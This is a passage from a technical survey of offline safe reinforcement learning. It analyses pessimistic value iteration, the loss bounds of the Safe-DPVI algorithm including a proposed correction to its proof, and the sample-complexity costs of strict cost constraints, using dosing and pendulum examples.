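In the reversed case, the best action has only one record, so pessimism nearly always rejects it. Pessimism then guarantees only that the loss is at most 6.9, which is uninformative because the loss can never exceed 1.

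Xiao and colleagues do find a reason to prefer pessimism when there are many actions. Suppose $m$ of $k$ actions, chosen at random, have unlimited records and the rest have one each. Optimism then has the better upper bound on loss only if the well-recorded actions are exactly the $m$ worst. The probability is one half with two actions and $m=1$, but 1 in 252 with ten actions and $m=5$. Actual losses in their simulations showed the same trend. In practice, though, which actions are well recorded isn't random. Data from clinicians who mostly give good doses suit pessimism, but optimism is a better fit when clinicians have avoided a better new drug.

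Xiao and colleagues prove that no rule can match the best of these rules on every problem, even with two actions. A rule with a slight built-in preference for one action does very well when that action is better. Two such rules, one favoring each action, can both stay within a constant factor of the worst-case optimum, but no single rule can match both. The ratio of a single rule's loss to the better-suited rule's loss can grow without limit as data accumulate.

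### Criteria that do favour pessimism

One reply is to judge an algorithm more leniently on harder problems. Xiao and colleagues divide the loss by the error in estimating the best action's value when that action is already known. This ratio is at most a constant times the square root of the logarithm of the number of records for pessimism, but it can exceed that rate by any factor for plain averages and optimism. The first row of the table shows why, since the best action's value is easy to estimate there but both of those rules usually choose a different action. Jin and colleagues' lower bound has a similar form, since it divides the loss by the uncertainty along the optimal path. Their optimality claim is therefore compatible with Xiao and colleagues' result for the unweighted worst case.

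*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) instead considers only problems in which the behaviour policy chooses the best action with probability at least $1/C^*$. For these problems, pessimism is worst-case optimal up to a logarithmic factor when $C^*\ge2$. If $C^*<2$, the behaviour policy chooses the best action more than half the time, so an agent that knew this could ignore the rewards and copy the most common action in a large dataset.

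For multi-step problems, *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) derives a lower bound by comparing each problem with a similar alternative. A state-action pair contributes more to this bound if the optimal policy visits it often, the value of the next state varies widely, or the behaviour policy rarely visits it. Matching this bound is a weaker standard than matching the best rule on every problem, so Xiao and colleagues' impossibility result doesn't rule it out.

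These criteria are all more lenient when the agent's data cover the best policy poorly. That is reasonable if nobody could expect the agent to find that policy, but a user who cares about missed opportunities may disagree. Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh (2023), in *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits*, start from a prior over the unknown rewards and minimise a high-probability bound on the agent's shortfall from the best action. They argue that penalising uncertainty is the wrong way to do this, because an uncertain action may also be very good.

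Suppose one dose is known to earn 0.5, and the data leave open whether another earns 0.3 or 0.9. A pessimistic policy chooses the known dose and guarantees 0.5, but it may fall 0.4 short of the better dose. A policy that gives the uncertain dose two-thirds of the time falls about 0.13 short in either case, but guarantees only 0.37. In simulations by Petrik and colleagues, their randomised method had lower regret than a pessimistic one. The choice depends on whether the user wants a high guaranteed return or a small shortfall, and the randomised method needs a credible prior.

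### Costs need a separate argument

These arguments concern values, where a bad guess loses return and a good one gains it, but a cost limit is different. Suppose a dose's true risk is slightly above the limit. Its recorded average falls below the limit in about half of large datasets, so an agent that uses plain averages accepts the dose about half the time. An optimistic agent, which uses the lower end of the cost bound, almost always accepts it.

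If the designer requires the agent to respect the limit in at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of datasets, the agent has to reject some doses whose average cost is only just below the limit. Adding $B_h$ to the estimated cost makes the agent reject them. The safety requirement is therefore the reason for pessimism about costs, whichever criterion the designer uses for return.

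## How much more return does an unknown safety constraint cost?

Safe-DPVI differs from PEVI mainly in how it chooses actions. PEVI picks the action with the highest pessimistic value $\hat Q_h$. Safe-DPVI picks the best distribution that passes the cost test:

$$\hat\pi_h(\cdot\mid s)=\arg\max_{\theta\in\hat\Gamma_h(s)}\mathbb E_{a\sim\theta}[\hat Q_h(s,a)].$$

It caps the resulting value at $H$, stores it as $\hat V_h(s)$ and moves to the previous step. The cost test keeps the policy safe, but it may reject the best safe policy. If it does, the agent loses return that PEVI would not have lost.

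Amani and Yang bound the total loss in their Theorem 1. Let $\bar B_h(s,a)$ be the larger of the two error bounds, $B_h(s,a)$ and $B'_h(s,a)$, and let

$$\alpha_h=2+\frac{2H}{\tau-\max_s\tau_h(s)}.$$

The denominator is the smallest safety margin that the baseline has in any state at step $h$. With probability at least $1-2\delta$, the theorem says, the learned policy is safe and

$$V_1^{\pi^*}(s)-V_1^{\hat\pi}(s)\le\max\Big\{\sum_{h=1}^H\alpha_h\,\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[\bar B_h],\ \sum_{h=1}^H\alpha_h\,\mathbb E_{\pi^0}[\bar B_h]\Big\}.$$

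Here $\pi^*$ is the best safe policy and $\pi^0$ is the baseline. PEVI's guarantee has the same form, except that 2 replaces $\alpha_h$, $B'_h$ replaces $\bar B_h$, and there is no sum for the baseline.

Amani and Yang write in their abstract that their bound "nearly" matches those of algorithms without a safety constraint, up to the average of the $\alpha_h$. That average can be very large. In the dosing task, with 24 hours and a margin of 0.8 percentage points, $\alpha_h$ is 6,002. For the pendulum, whose margin is at most 0.01, it is at least 20,002. The bounds match in how fast they shrink as data accumulate, but for a given dataset, Amani and Yang's guarantee can be thousands of times weaker than PEVI's.

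### Why PEVI's argument fails

PEVI's proof can drop the optimisation error because $\hat\pi$ always takes the action with the highest estimated value. Safe-DPVI takes the highest estimate only among permitted distributions. If $\pi^*_h(\cdot\mid s)$ fails the cost test, its estimated value may exceed that of every permitted distribution, in which case the optimisation error is positive. The loss carries over to earlier steps because the agent backs up a value that is too low.

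This happens in most problems where the limit matters. If riskier doses give higher returns, the best safe policy takes as much risk as the limit allows, so its expected cost is exactly $\tau$. No amount of data then guarantees that it passes the test.

### Mixing the best policy with the baseline

The solution is to find a permitted distribution close to $\pi^*$. Pacchiano and colleagues had the same problem in their 2020 work on bandits, and their solution multiplies the guarantee by a factor that depends on the inverse of the safety margin. Amani and Yang's proof shows where such a factor comes from.

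Fix a state and a step, and consider the mixture that follows $\pi^*$ with probability $\gamma$ and the baseline otherwise. Write $x=\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[u_h]$ for the upper cost of $\pi^*$, and suppose that $x$ exceeds $\tau$. If the agent uses the baseline's known cost, the mixture passes the test when

$$\gamma x+(1-\gamma)\tau_h(s)\le\tau.$$

The largest $\gamma$ that satisfies this gives

$$1-\gamma=\frac{x-\tau}{x-\tau_h(s)}.$$

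The right side grows with $x$, and $x$ is at most $\tau+2\,\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[B_h]$ because $\pi^*$ is truly safe. Therefore

$$1-\gamma\le\frac{2\,\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[B_h]}{\tau-\tau_h(s)+2\,\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[B_h]}\le\frac{2\,\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[B_h]}{\tau-\tau_h(s)}.$$

The safety margin appears in the denominator because the upper cost of $\pi^*$ may exceed the limit by $2\,\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[B_h]$, and the baseline has to offset the excess. A baseline far below the limit can offset it with a small share of the mixture. Suppose the cost bound on the best dose is 0.1 percentage points. The baseline's share is then at most 20 percent with a margin of 0.8 points, but could be as high as 67 percent with a margin of 0.1 points.

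The mixture appears only in the proof. The agent cannot compute it without knowing $\pi^*$, but does not need to. It searches a set that contains the mixture, so whatever it picks has an estimated value at least as high as the mixture's.

### A bound with a separate term for each error

Amani and Yang's factor $\alpha_h$ multiplies the larger of the two error bounds, so a wide bound on values gets multiplied by $2H/(\tau-\tau_h)$ even when the agent knows the costs exactly. The derivation below, which is not in their paper, treats the two errors separately. It assumes that both error bounds hold and that the agent uses the baseline's known cost in mixtures.

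Pessimistic values are never negative, because the algorithm replaces negative estimates with zero. The baseline's share of the mixture therefore contributes at least zero, and we can drop it. So $\hat V_h(s)$ is either $H$, in which case it is not below the true optimal value, or it satisfies

$$\hat V_h(s)\ge\gamma\,\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[\hat Q_h(s,a)].$$

Let $D_h(s)=V_h^{\pi^*}(s)-\hat V_h(s)$ be the amount by which the agent underestimates the optimal value. In the second case,

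$$D_h(s)\le\gamma\big(V_h^{\pi^*}(s)-\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[\hat Q_h(s,a)]\big)+(1-\gamma)V_h^{\pi^*}(s).$$

The bracket contains the ordinary error in estimating values. As in PEVI, $\hat Q_h$ falls short of the true backup of $\hat V_{h+1}$ by at most $2B'_h$, so the bracket is at most

$$\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\big[2B'_h(s,a)+D_{h+1}(s')\big].$$

The last term, $(1-\gamma)V_h^{\pi^*}(s)$, is the price of the cost test. The optimal value is at most $H$, and the mixing argument limits $1-\gamma$.

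Now work backward from the end of the episode, where $D_{H+1}=0$. If a non-negative sum bounds $D_{h+1}$, then multiplying that sum by $\gamma\le1$ cannot make it larger, so the errors simply add up along the path of $\pi^*$. Pessimism also guarantees that $\hat V_1(s)$ is at most the true return of $\hat\pi$, just as in PEVI. The result is

$$V_1^{\pi^*}(s)-V_1^{\hat\pi}(s)\le\sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\Big[2B'_h(s_h,a_h)+\frac{2H\,B_h(s_h,a_h)}{\tau-\tau_h(s_h)}\Big].$$

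The first term is PEVI's guarantee, and the second is the additional loss in return from not knowing the constraint. If the agent knows all costs exactly, $B_h$ is zero and the second term disappears.

For a pendulum state and action that appear at the first step of all 100,000 trajectories, the count-based bounds calculated earlier are 4.2 for values and 0.0009 for costs. Even if the baseline has zero cost, this one step adds about 84,000 to the published formula's bound on lost return. It adds about 27 to the separated formula's bound, of which 8.4 comes from values and 18 from costs. Since the total return cannot exceed 100, the separated formula's guarantee is still useless when terms of this size are added over many steps, but it is much less extreme.

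The separated bound also depends on the safety margin only in the states that $\pi^*$ visits. Suppose the baseline's risk is 0.2 percent for nearly all patients but 0.95 percent for a rare group. The published $\alpha_h$ applies the rare group's margin of 0.05 points to everyone, which makes its second term 16 times larger. The separated bound applies that margin only to the rare group, in proportion to how often $\pi^*$ visits that group's states.

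A similar argument shows that the loss of return disappears in states where the limit does not bind. If the expected cost of $\pi^*$ is below the limit by $g$, the excess to offset is at most $2\,\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[B_h]-g$. If the best dose has a risk of 0.6 percent, this excess is zero once the cost bound falls to 0.2 percentage points.

### Two steps in the published proof

The published proof uses the baseline's known cost in mixtures, but Safe-DPVI's definition of the permitted set does not. The same step is correct in the online paper by Amani and colleagues because the safe set there uses the known cost, which makes the baseline's upper cost exactly $\tau_h(s)$.

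Theorem 1 can fail under the offline paper's definition. In one counterexample, an episode has two steps and a cost limit of 0.2. The first step has two actions, which both earn nothing and cost 0.1. The baseline's action leads to state Y, where every action earns 0.4 and costs 0.1. The other action leads to state X, where the baseline's action also earns 0.4 and costs 0.1, but a second action earns 1 and costs exactly 0.2. The best safe policy goes to X and takes the second action, for a return of 1.

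Suppose the data cover everything except the baseline's action in X. The upper cost of the second action stays above 0.2, however many records there are. The baseline's action in X has no records, so its upper cost is 1. Every mixture of the two actions fails the test, so the agent may only follow the baseline in X. The agent's return is then 0.4 whichever state it goes to, a loss of 0.6.

Both sums in Theorem 1 nevertheless shrink to zero as records accumulate. The best policy's path contains only well-recorded actions, and so does the baseline's, because the baseline goes to Y and never reaches X. Here $\alpha_h$ is 42, so the theorem's bound falls below 0.6 once the two error bounds along each path add up to less than about 0.014.

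If the agent used the baseline's known cost, it could take the second action in X most of the time, and the loss would shrink as the data grew. Without that change, the agent needs good data on the baseline's actions in the states that $\pi^*$ visits. The baseline's upper cost can exceed its true cost by $2\,\mathbb E_{\pi^0}[B_h]$, which leaves an effective margin of

$$\tau-\tau_h(s)-2\,\mathbb E_{\pi^0}[B_h].$$

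The published bound still holds when the agent makes only one decision, because the baseline and the best policy then act in the same state and the second sum accounts for the baseline's missing data.

The other doubtful step is in the induction. Amani and Yang assume that the error at step $h+1$ is at most the larger of two sums, one along the path of $\pi^*$ and one along the path of $\pi^0$. They then treat the error as at most the sum for whichever policy they are following. Suppose that from some state onward the sum is 1 for $\pi^*$ and 3 for $\pi^0$. Under their assumption the error could be 3, but the step for $\pi^*$ treats it as at most 1.

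To use the assumption correctly, the proof would have to take the larger sum again in each new state. The final bound would then include paths that switch between the two policies. The data can cover actions on such a path poorly even if they cover each policy's own path well. In the example above, the missing record lies on a path that follows $\pi^*$ to X and then switches to the baseline.

The maximum comes from an unnecessary step in the proof. Amani and Yang replace the non-negative estimates $\hat Q_h$ with their untruncated versions, which may be negative. They then need the sum along the baseline's path to show that the baseline's share does no harm. Keeping the truncation, as in the separated derivation, makes this immediate, so the induction needs only one sum.

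The correction therefore strengthens the theorem. If the agent uses the baseline's known cost, the separated bound holds, and each of its terms is at most $\alpha_h\bar B_h$. So the first sum in Theorem 1 is enough alone, and the data need not cover the baseline. This still assumes a valid Bellman quantifier.

### The loss in the two-action example

In the earlier single-decision example, the baseline earns 0.4 at a known cost of 0.1, and a second action earns 1 at a cost of 0.2, which equals the limit. Suppose the agent knows both rewards, so $B'$ is zero and all the loss comes from the cost test. If the agent takes the second action with probability $q$, it loses $0.6(1-q)$ compared with the best safe policy. The table compares this loss with the guarantee $2HB/(\tau-\tau_h)$ and with two tighter versions, again for a recorded average cost of exactly 0.2.

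| Records | Return lost | $2HB/(\tau-\tau_h)$ | With the exact mixing formula | With the baseline's reward as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.35 | 2.7 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.13 |

With 100 records, the guarantee of 2.7 is useless because the agent cannot lose more than 0.6 even if it always follows the baseline. With 10,000 records, the guarantee is informative but still nearly four times the actual loss.

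Part of the gap comes from rounding up the mixing formula. The baseline's share is at most $2B/(\tau-\tau_h+2B)$, which never exceeds 1, but the guarantee omits the $2B$ in the denominator. This loosens the bound most when data are scarce. With 100 records, restoring the term lowers the bound from 2.7 to 0.73.

In the guarantee, each use of the baseline also counts as a loss of the maximum return, which is 1 here. The baseline earns 0.4, so the agent loses only 0.6 each time. The last column includes this correction.

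The remainder is the allowance for an unlucky dataset. The table assumes that the recorded average is exactly right, but the guarantee has to hold even if that average is too high by $B$. If it is, the agent takes the second action less often and loses exactly the amount in the last column. No tighter guarantee for Safe-DPVI can be derived from $B$ alone.

### When the baseline's return matters

In bandit problems, Pacchiano and colleagues include the baseline's reward in the guarantee itself. For an agent that learns as it acts, their bound on the total reward lost is proportional to

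$$1+\frac{1-r_0}{\tau-c_0},$$

apart from terms for the number of features and rounds. Here $r_0$ and $c_0$ are the reward and cost of the known safe action, and 1 is the highest possible reward. A cautious action with a low reward can therefore be a worse baseline than one that costs more and earns much more. In the two-action example the fraction is $0.6/0.1=6$. A baseline with zero cost and zero reward would have twice the margin but a fraction of $1/0.2=5$, which is only slightly better.

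Over many steps, the return lost by using the baseline depends on how the baseline affects later rewards. Suppose an agent controls a machine for 24 hours and earns 1 for each hour in which it takes the best action. Each hour, there is a 1 percent chance that the cost test forces it to use the baseline. If the baseline shuts the machine down for the rest of the day, the agent loses about 2.8 on average. If the baseline only slows the machine and halves that hour's reward, the average loss is 0.12.

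For the shutdown, a factor close to $H$ is appropriate. The separated bound can replace $H$ with the number of remaining steps, $H-h+1$, because the total remaining reward cannot exceed it. In this example, the bound on lost return is then $0.01\times(24+23+\dots+1)=3.0$, close to the true loss of 2.8. Using $H$ at every step would give 5.8.

For the slower machine, the bound is far too pessimistic even with this improvement. The derivation drops the baseline's share of the value, although following the baseline for an hour leaves nearly all of the day's reward intact. Keeping that share replaces $(1-\gamma)V_h^{\pi^*}(s)$ with

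$$(1-\gamma)\big(V_h^{\pi^*}(s)-\mathbb E_{\pi^0}[\hat Q_h(s,a)]\big).$$

The bracket is the loss from using the baseline once and then acting optimally, plus the error in the baseline's estimated value. Such a bound needs some data on the baseline's actions in states that $\pi^*$ visits. But a rough estimate of their value is often enough, because its error is multiplied by $1-\gamma$, which is small when the cost data are good.

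### How much a user can verify

A user cannot evaluate any of these guarantees exactly, because they average the error bounds over the unknown path of $\pi^*$. But the agent can compute a lower limit on the learned policy's return and an upper limit on the best safe policy's return. The lower limit is its pessimistic value $\hat V_1(s)$. To get the upper limit, it can repeat the backward calculation, this time adding an error bound to each value and permitting every distribution whose lowest plausible cost, $\mathbb E_\theta[\hat C_h-B_h]$, meets the cost limit. This larger set contains the true safe set if the cost bound holds.

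The difference between the two results bounds the loss without using $\alpha_h$ or the path of $\pi^*$. The optimistic run produces a different value function, so it needs its own Bellman quantifier, and the joint guarantee then holds with probability at least $1-3\delta$. In the two-action example, the optimistic calculation gives 1 and the pessimistic one gives 0.65 with 100 records. The difference of 0.35 equals the return lost.

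### How much of the price is unavoidable?

A better algorithm could use tighter bounds, but it could not eliminate the loss of return. Suppose the second action's cost is either 0.200 or 0.204, and there are 10,000 records, each showing whether an incident occurred. The recorded average has a standard error of 0.004, so the two cases often produce similar data.

If the second action's cost is 0.204, a safe mixture can use that action at most $0.1/0.104$ of the time, or about 96 percent. An algorithm that must meet the limit in at least 95 percent of datasets must therefore keep to this cap in at least 95 percent of them. Changing the cost from 0.204 to 0.200 changes the probability of any set of datasets by at most about 38 percentage points. So when the cost is 0.200, the algorithm must still keep to the cap in at least about 57 percent of datasets, even though it could safely take the second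 action every time. In those datasets it loses at least 0.023 in return.

Safe-DPVI with Hoeffding's bound and the baseline's known cost loses 0.07 with the same number of records when the average is exactly right. A better cost bound could recover some of the difference. But the unavoidable part of the loss, like the extra loss in the separated bound, is proportional to the uncertainty about the cost and, when that uncertainty is small, inversely proportional to the safety margin.

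## How much data do the guarantees need?

The bounds on lost return depend on how well the data cover a path that nobody knows in advance. To turn them into a number of trajectories, Amani and Yang add an assumption about the behaviour policy $\bar\pi$. Let

$$\Sigma_h=\mathbb E_{\bar\pi}\big[\phi(s_h,a_h)\phi(s_h,a_h)^\top\big].$$

They assume that the least eigenvalue of $\Sigma_h$ is at least some $\bar c>0$ at every step. In a plain table with one-hot features, this means that every state-action pair occurs with probability at least $\bar c$ at every step. Their Theorem 2 then says that in a linear MDP, with probability at least $1-3\delta$, the learned policy is safe and

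$$V_1^{\pi^*}(s)-V_1^{\hat\pi}(s)\le\frac{\sqrt2\,\bar\beta\sum_{h=1}^H\alpha_h}{\sqrt{2\lambda+\bar cK}}.$$

Here $\bar\beta$ is the larger of the multipliers $\beta$ and $\beta'$, and $\alpha_h$ is the factor from Theorem 1 that grows as the safety margin shrinks.

### Where the rate comes from

The matrix $\Sigma_h$ describes the behaviour policy's average coverage, but a particular dataset can turn out worse. A matrix version of the Chernoff inequality limits how much worse. If

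$$K\ge\frac8{\bar c}\ln\frac{dH}\delta,$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the least eigenvalue of $\Lambda_h$ is at least $\lambda+\bar cK/2$ at every step. In a table, the rarest pair should appear at least $\bar cK$ times on average, and the condition makes it very unlikely that any pair appears less than half that often. (The statement of Theorem 2 omits this condition, but the proof needs it.)

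Feature vectors have length at most 1, so for every state and action

$$\|\phi(s,a)\|_{\Lambda_h^{-1}}\le\sqrt{\frac{2}{2\lambda+\bar cK}}.$$

Multiplying by $\bar\beta$ gives an upper limit on both error bounds that holds everywhere, and summing these limits with weights $\alpha_h$ gives the theorem. Once $\bar cK$ is much larger than $\lambda$, the bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt K$, up to a logarithmic factor.

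$\bar c$ can't exceed $1/d$, because the $d$ eigenvalues of $\Sigma_h$ add up to at most 1, although Amani and Yang call it an absolute constant. Jin and colleagues make the dependence on $d$ explicit by assuming a smallest eigenvalue of $c/d$, and their bound for PEVI is then of order $d^{3/2}H^2/\sqrt K$. Substituting $c/d$ for $\bar c$ in Theorem 2 gives $d^{3/2}H^3/(m\sqrt K)$, where $m$ is the baseline's smallest margin.

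Uniform coverage also makes Theorem 1 true in this special case. The earlier counterexample needed a state where the data had no record of the baseline's action, which uniform coverage rules out. Suppose every error bound is at most $b$. If $2b\le m$, a mixture that gives the baseline a share of $2b/m$ passes the published cost test. If $2b>m$, the claimed bound on lost return already exceeds $H$. So Theorem 2 holds for Safe-DPVI as published, provided the Bellman quantifier is valid.

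### Covering everything or only the best path

For PEVI, Jin and colleagues show that the $1/\sqrt K$ rate needs much less. Let $\Sigma^*_h$ be the feature matrix for the optimal policy instead of the behaviour policy, and suppose that $\Lambda_h$ is at least $I+c^\dagger K\Sigma^*_h$ in every direction, for some constant $c^\dagger>0$. If $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_r$ are the nonzero eigenvalues of $\Sigma^*_h$, then

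$$\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\big[\|\phi\|_{\Lambda_h^{-1}}\big]\le\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma^*_h\Lambda_h^{-1}\big)}\le\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^r\frac{\mu_j}{1+c^\dagger K\mu_j}}\le\sqrt{\frac r{c^\dagger K}}.$$

Directions that the optimal policy never uses add nothing to $r$. In the pendulum's table, a policy that always makes the same push in a given state uses at most 50 of the 750 state-action pairs at each step, so $r$ is at most 50. Uniform coverage requires data on all 750 pairs.

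That requirement is hard to reconcile with safety. In the dosing task, clinicians would need to have given every dangerous dose to every kind of patient at every hour. A behaviour policy that stays within a 1 percent limit can give a dose certain to cause an incident at most 1 percent of the time, so data collected safely cover the worst doses poorly.

Safe-DPVI doesn't need those records if it uses the baseline's known cost in mixtures. The bound derived earlier has separate terms for values and costs and depends only on the optimal policy's path, so the calculation above applies to both terms. For limits on total cost, *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise requires coverage of fixed policies, whereas an earlier method required coverage of all sequences of policies.

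### The pendulum simulation

Amani and Yang tested Safe-DPVI on the simulated pendulum with its cost limit of 0.01. The 50 states combine 10 angles with 5 speeds. In each of 100 runs, they picked a safe behaviour policy at random, used it to generate datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 trajectories, and ran Safe-DPVI on each dataset. Each learned policy then controlled the pendulum for 100 episodes from random starting states.

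Amani and Yang report their results only as curves of reward and success rate, with shaded bands for one standard deviation. The success rate is the fraction of steps that the pendulum spends within 60 degrees of upright. They say the curves show a high success rate and, for large enough datasets, more reward than the behaviour policy earns. They also call the learned policy near-optimal, but the reward plot compares it only with the behaviour policy.

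A success rate is a weaker test than the constraint. A policy that meets the limit in every state should keep the pendulum in a safe state at least 99 percent of the time after the first step. But a policy can also reach 99 percent while taking a large risk in a state it rarely visits.

The printed settings also make the 1 percent risk limit impossible for any policy to meet. Each push has a 20 percent chance of a disturbance, which adds a torque of −6, −3, 3 or 6 with equal probability. At the stated time step of 1, a change of 3 in torque shifts the next angle by 9 radians, or one full turn plus 156 degrees. The safe range is 120 degrees wide, so the intended push and the pushes with 3 more and 3 less torque can't all end inside it, even after rounding to the grid of angles. Each of these three outcomes has at least a 5 percent chance, so every push has at least a 5 percent risk of ending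 outside the safe range.

A much smaller time step would make the disturbances harmless. But a pendulum hanging straight down could not swing to within 60 degrees of upright in one such step, so every policy would break the limit in that state. The simulation probably used different settings from those in the paper, or a looser definition of a safe policy.

### What the theorem says at these settings

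The settings can still show how much data Theorem 2 asks for. With $d=750$, $\bar c$ is at most $1/750$. The sample condition at $\delta=0.01$ then requires

$$K\ge8\times750\times\ln\frac{750\times100}{0.01}\approx95{,}000,$$

which only the largest dataset meets.

A safe behaviour policy makes the requirement much larger. At most 4 of the 10 angles lie within 60 degrees of upright, so at least 30 states are unsafe, and they have at least 450 state-action pairs. A policy that meets the limit enters those states with probability at most 1 percent at each step, so the rarest of the 450 pairs has probability at most $0.01/450$, or 1 in 45,000. The same upper bound on $\bar c$ holds for any 750 features of length at most 1, including the random ones that Amani and Yang used. The condition therefore requires about 5.7 million trajectories, 57 times as many as the largest dataset contains.

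Even with the most favourable value, $\bar c=1/750$, the bound is far above any possible loss. With $\alpha_h$ at its minimum of 20,002 and $K=100{,}000$, the theorem gives

$$\frac{\sqrt2\times75{,}000\,c\,\sqrt{\ln(dK/\delta)}\times100\times20{,}002}{\sqrt{2+133}}\approx1.8\times10^{10}\,c\,\sqrt{\ln(dK/\delta)},$$

where $c$ is the unspecified constant in $\beta'$. With the logarithm included, this is about $9\times10^{10}\,c$, while the maximum return is 100. If $c$ is 1, the bound falls below 100 only at about $2\times10^{23}$ trajectories.

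This figure is so large mostly because the analysis is loose. With count-based error bounds and the separate terms for values and costs, about 18 million records of each state-action pair on the optimal path would bring the guarantee below 100. Collecting them would take about 13 billion trajectories if the data were spread evenly over all 750 pairs, or 18 million if every trajectory followed the optimal path. Both numbers are far more than the simulation's datasets contain.

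A designer can still learn something from such a loose bound. When the constraint term dominates and $\bar c$ is proportional to $1/d$, the number of trajectories that Theorem 2 requires for a loss of at most $\varepsilon$ is proportional to

$$\frac{d^3H^6}{m^2\varepsilon^2},$$

apart from logarithms. Halving the target loss therefore quadruples the requirement, as does halving the margin. Doubling the number of features multiplies it by 8, and doubling the horizon by 64. So a designer who can find a baseline with twice the margin gains as much, in terms of the guarantee, as from four times the data.

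The bound can't rank two algorithms or predict how well a policy will perform. A value of $10^{10}$ is compatible with a near-optimal policy and with one that earns nothing. The bound is also only an upper limit, so the true data requirement may grow more slowly with $d$, $H$ or $1/m$. Only a lower bound can show which of these factors are unavoidable.

### Is a small margin always expensive?

In the worst case, the amount of data needed does depend on the margin. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) studies agents with a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action they request. Rewards and costs continue indefinitely but shrink by a factor $\gamma$ at each step, so the effective horizon is $H=1/(1-\gamma)$. The limit applies to total cost. The Slater constant $\zeta$, the largest amount by which any policy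 stays below the limit, serves as the margin.

"Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs" compares two goals, both of which require the learned policy's return to be within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe return. Under relaxed feasibility, the policy's total cost may exceed the limit by up to $\varepsilon$. Under strict feasibility, it may not exceed the limit. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and effective horizon $H$, the relaxed goal takes about $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ samples, the same as a problem with no constraint. The strict goal takes about $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$, where $\zeta$ is the largest margin by which any policy can stay under the cost limit. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can do substantially better than this on every problem.

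The extra factor comes from how errors in estimated cost reduce return. Vaswani and colleagues illustrate this with two actions, restated here in terms of costs. One action gives a reward of 1 and has a cost 0.1 above the limit, while the other gives no reward and has a cost 0.1 below it. The best safe policy uses each action half the time, for an average reward of 0.5. If the agent overestimates the second action's cost by 0.01, it has to use that action 52.6 percent of the time, which reduces the return by 0.026. If the two costs are only 0.02 above and below the limit, the same error reduces the return by 0.17.

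In general, a cost error of $\varepsilon'$ can reduce return by about $\varepsilon'H/\zeta$. To keep the loss below $\varepsilon$, the agent has to estimate total cost to within $\varepsilon\zeta/H$. Substituting this smaller error for $\varepsilon$ in $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ gives the strict rate. An agent with the relaxed goal doesn't need this accuracy because it can loosen the limit slightly, so that an error doesn't exclude the best policy.

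Algorithms for the strict goal tighten the limit instead. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024), which works with fixed datasets, tightens it by the margin times $\varepsilon$. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1. Mixing a share $\varepsilon$ of the safest policy into the best one brings the cost within the tightened limit and lowers the return by at most $\varepsilon$, so the tightened limit still permits a good policy. A smaller margin leaves less room to tighten the limit, so the cost estimates must be more accurate.

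The same pattern recurs in other settings. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (Liu, Yang and Vaswani, 2025) extends the analysis to linear features, and *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) extends it to episodic problems and to agents that learn without a simulator. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors.

| Setting | Excess cost up to $\varepsilon$ allowed | No excess allowed |
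|---|---|---|
| Table with simulator (Vaswani and colleagues) | $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ | $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ |
| Linear features with simulator (Liu and colleagues) | $d^2H^4/\varepsilon^2$ | $d^2H^6/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ |
| Table, learning online (*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*) | $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ | $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ |

In every row, allowing no excess multiplies the amount of data required by $H^2/\zeta^2$. For the linear case, Liu and colleagues only conjecture that the dependence on $d$, $\varepsilon$ and $\zeta$ is the best possible.

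In the dosing task, the total limit is 0.24 incidents over 24 hours. If the baseline is the safest policy, $\zeta$ is $24\times0.008=0.192$, and the factor is about 15,600. This factor overstates how much data the designer saves by tolerating small violations, because the comparison uses the same $\varepsilon$ for return and cost. If the designer accepts a loss of 1 in return, the relaxed goal also lets the expected number of incidents rise to 1.24, about five times the limit. Holding the excess to a tenth of the limit requires $\varepsilon=0.024$, which takes about 1,700 times as much data as $\varepsilon=1$. Allowing no excess takes only about nine times as much data as that.

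The number of samples needed also depends on the margin $\zeta$ when the dataset is fixed, although one guarantee doesn't show this explicitly. *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (Chen, Zhang and Wen, 2022) guarantees zero violations with a number of samples proportional to $H^4/\varepsilon^2$, assuming that some policy has a margin of $\varphi H$ for a known constant $\varphi$. Substituting $\zeta=\varphi H$ into the lower bound of Vaswani and colleagues gives $SAH^3/(\varepsilon^2\varphi^2)$. This bound also applies to fixed datasets, because anyone with a simulator can generate one, so the constant in Chen and colleagues' guarantee must depend on $\varphi$. Chen and colleagues also prove that no offline algorithm can guarantee zero violations without a positive margin.

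These lower bounds concern total cost, so their powers of $H$ don't automatically apply to Safe-DPVI. Their dependence on the margin does apply, because a total limit and a per-step limit are the same when there is only one decision, as in the earlier example where a cost could be 0.200 or 0.204.

But the Slater constant is the margin of the safest policy that exists, while Theorem 2 uses the margin of whichever baseline the agent knows. Suppose the baseline's risk is 0.95 percent an hour, and the data show that another dose has a risk of at most 0.2 percent. Safe-DPVI can mix that dose with riskier ones, since its cost test accepts any distribution with a low enough upper cost. The relevant margin is then at least 0.8 percentage points instead of 0.05. A proof based on the safest well-recorded option in each state would use this larger margin, which would shrink the constraint term by a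 factor of 16 in this example.

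## What changes when the limit is on total cost over an episode?

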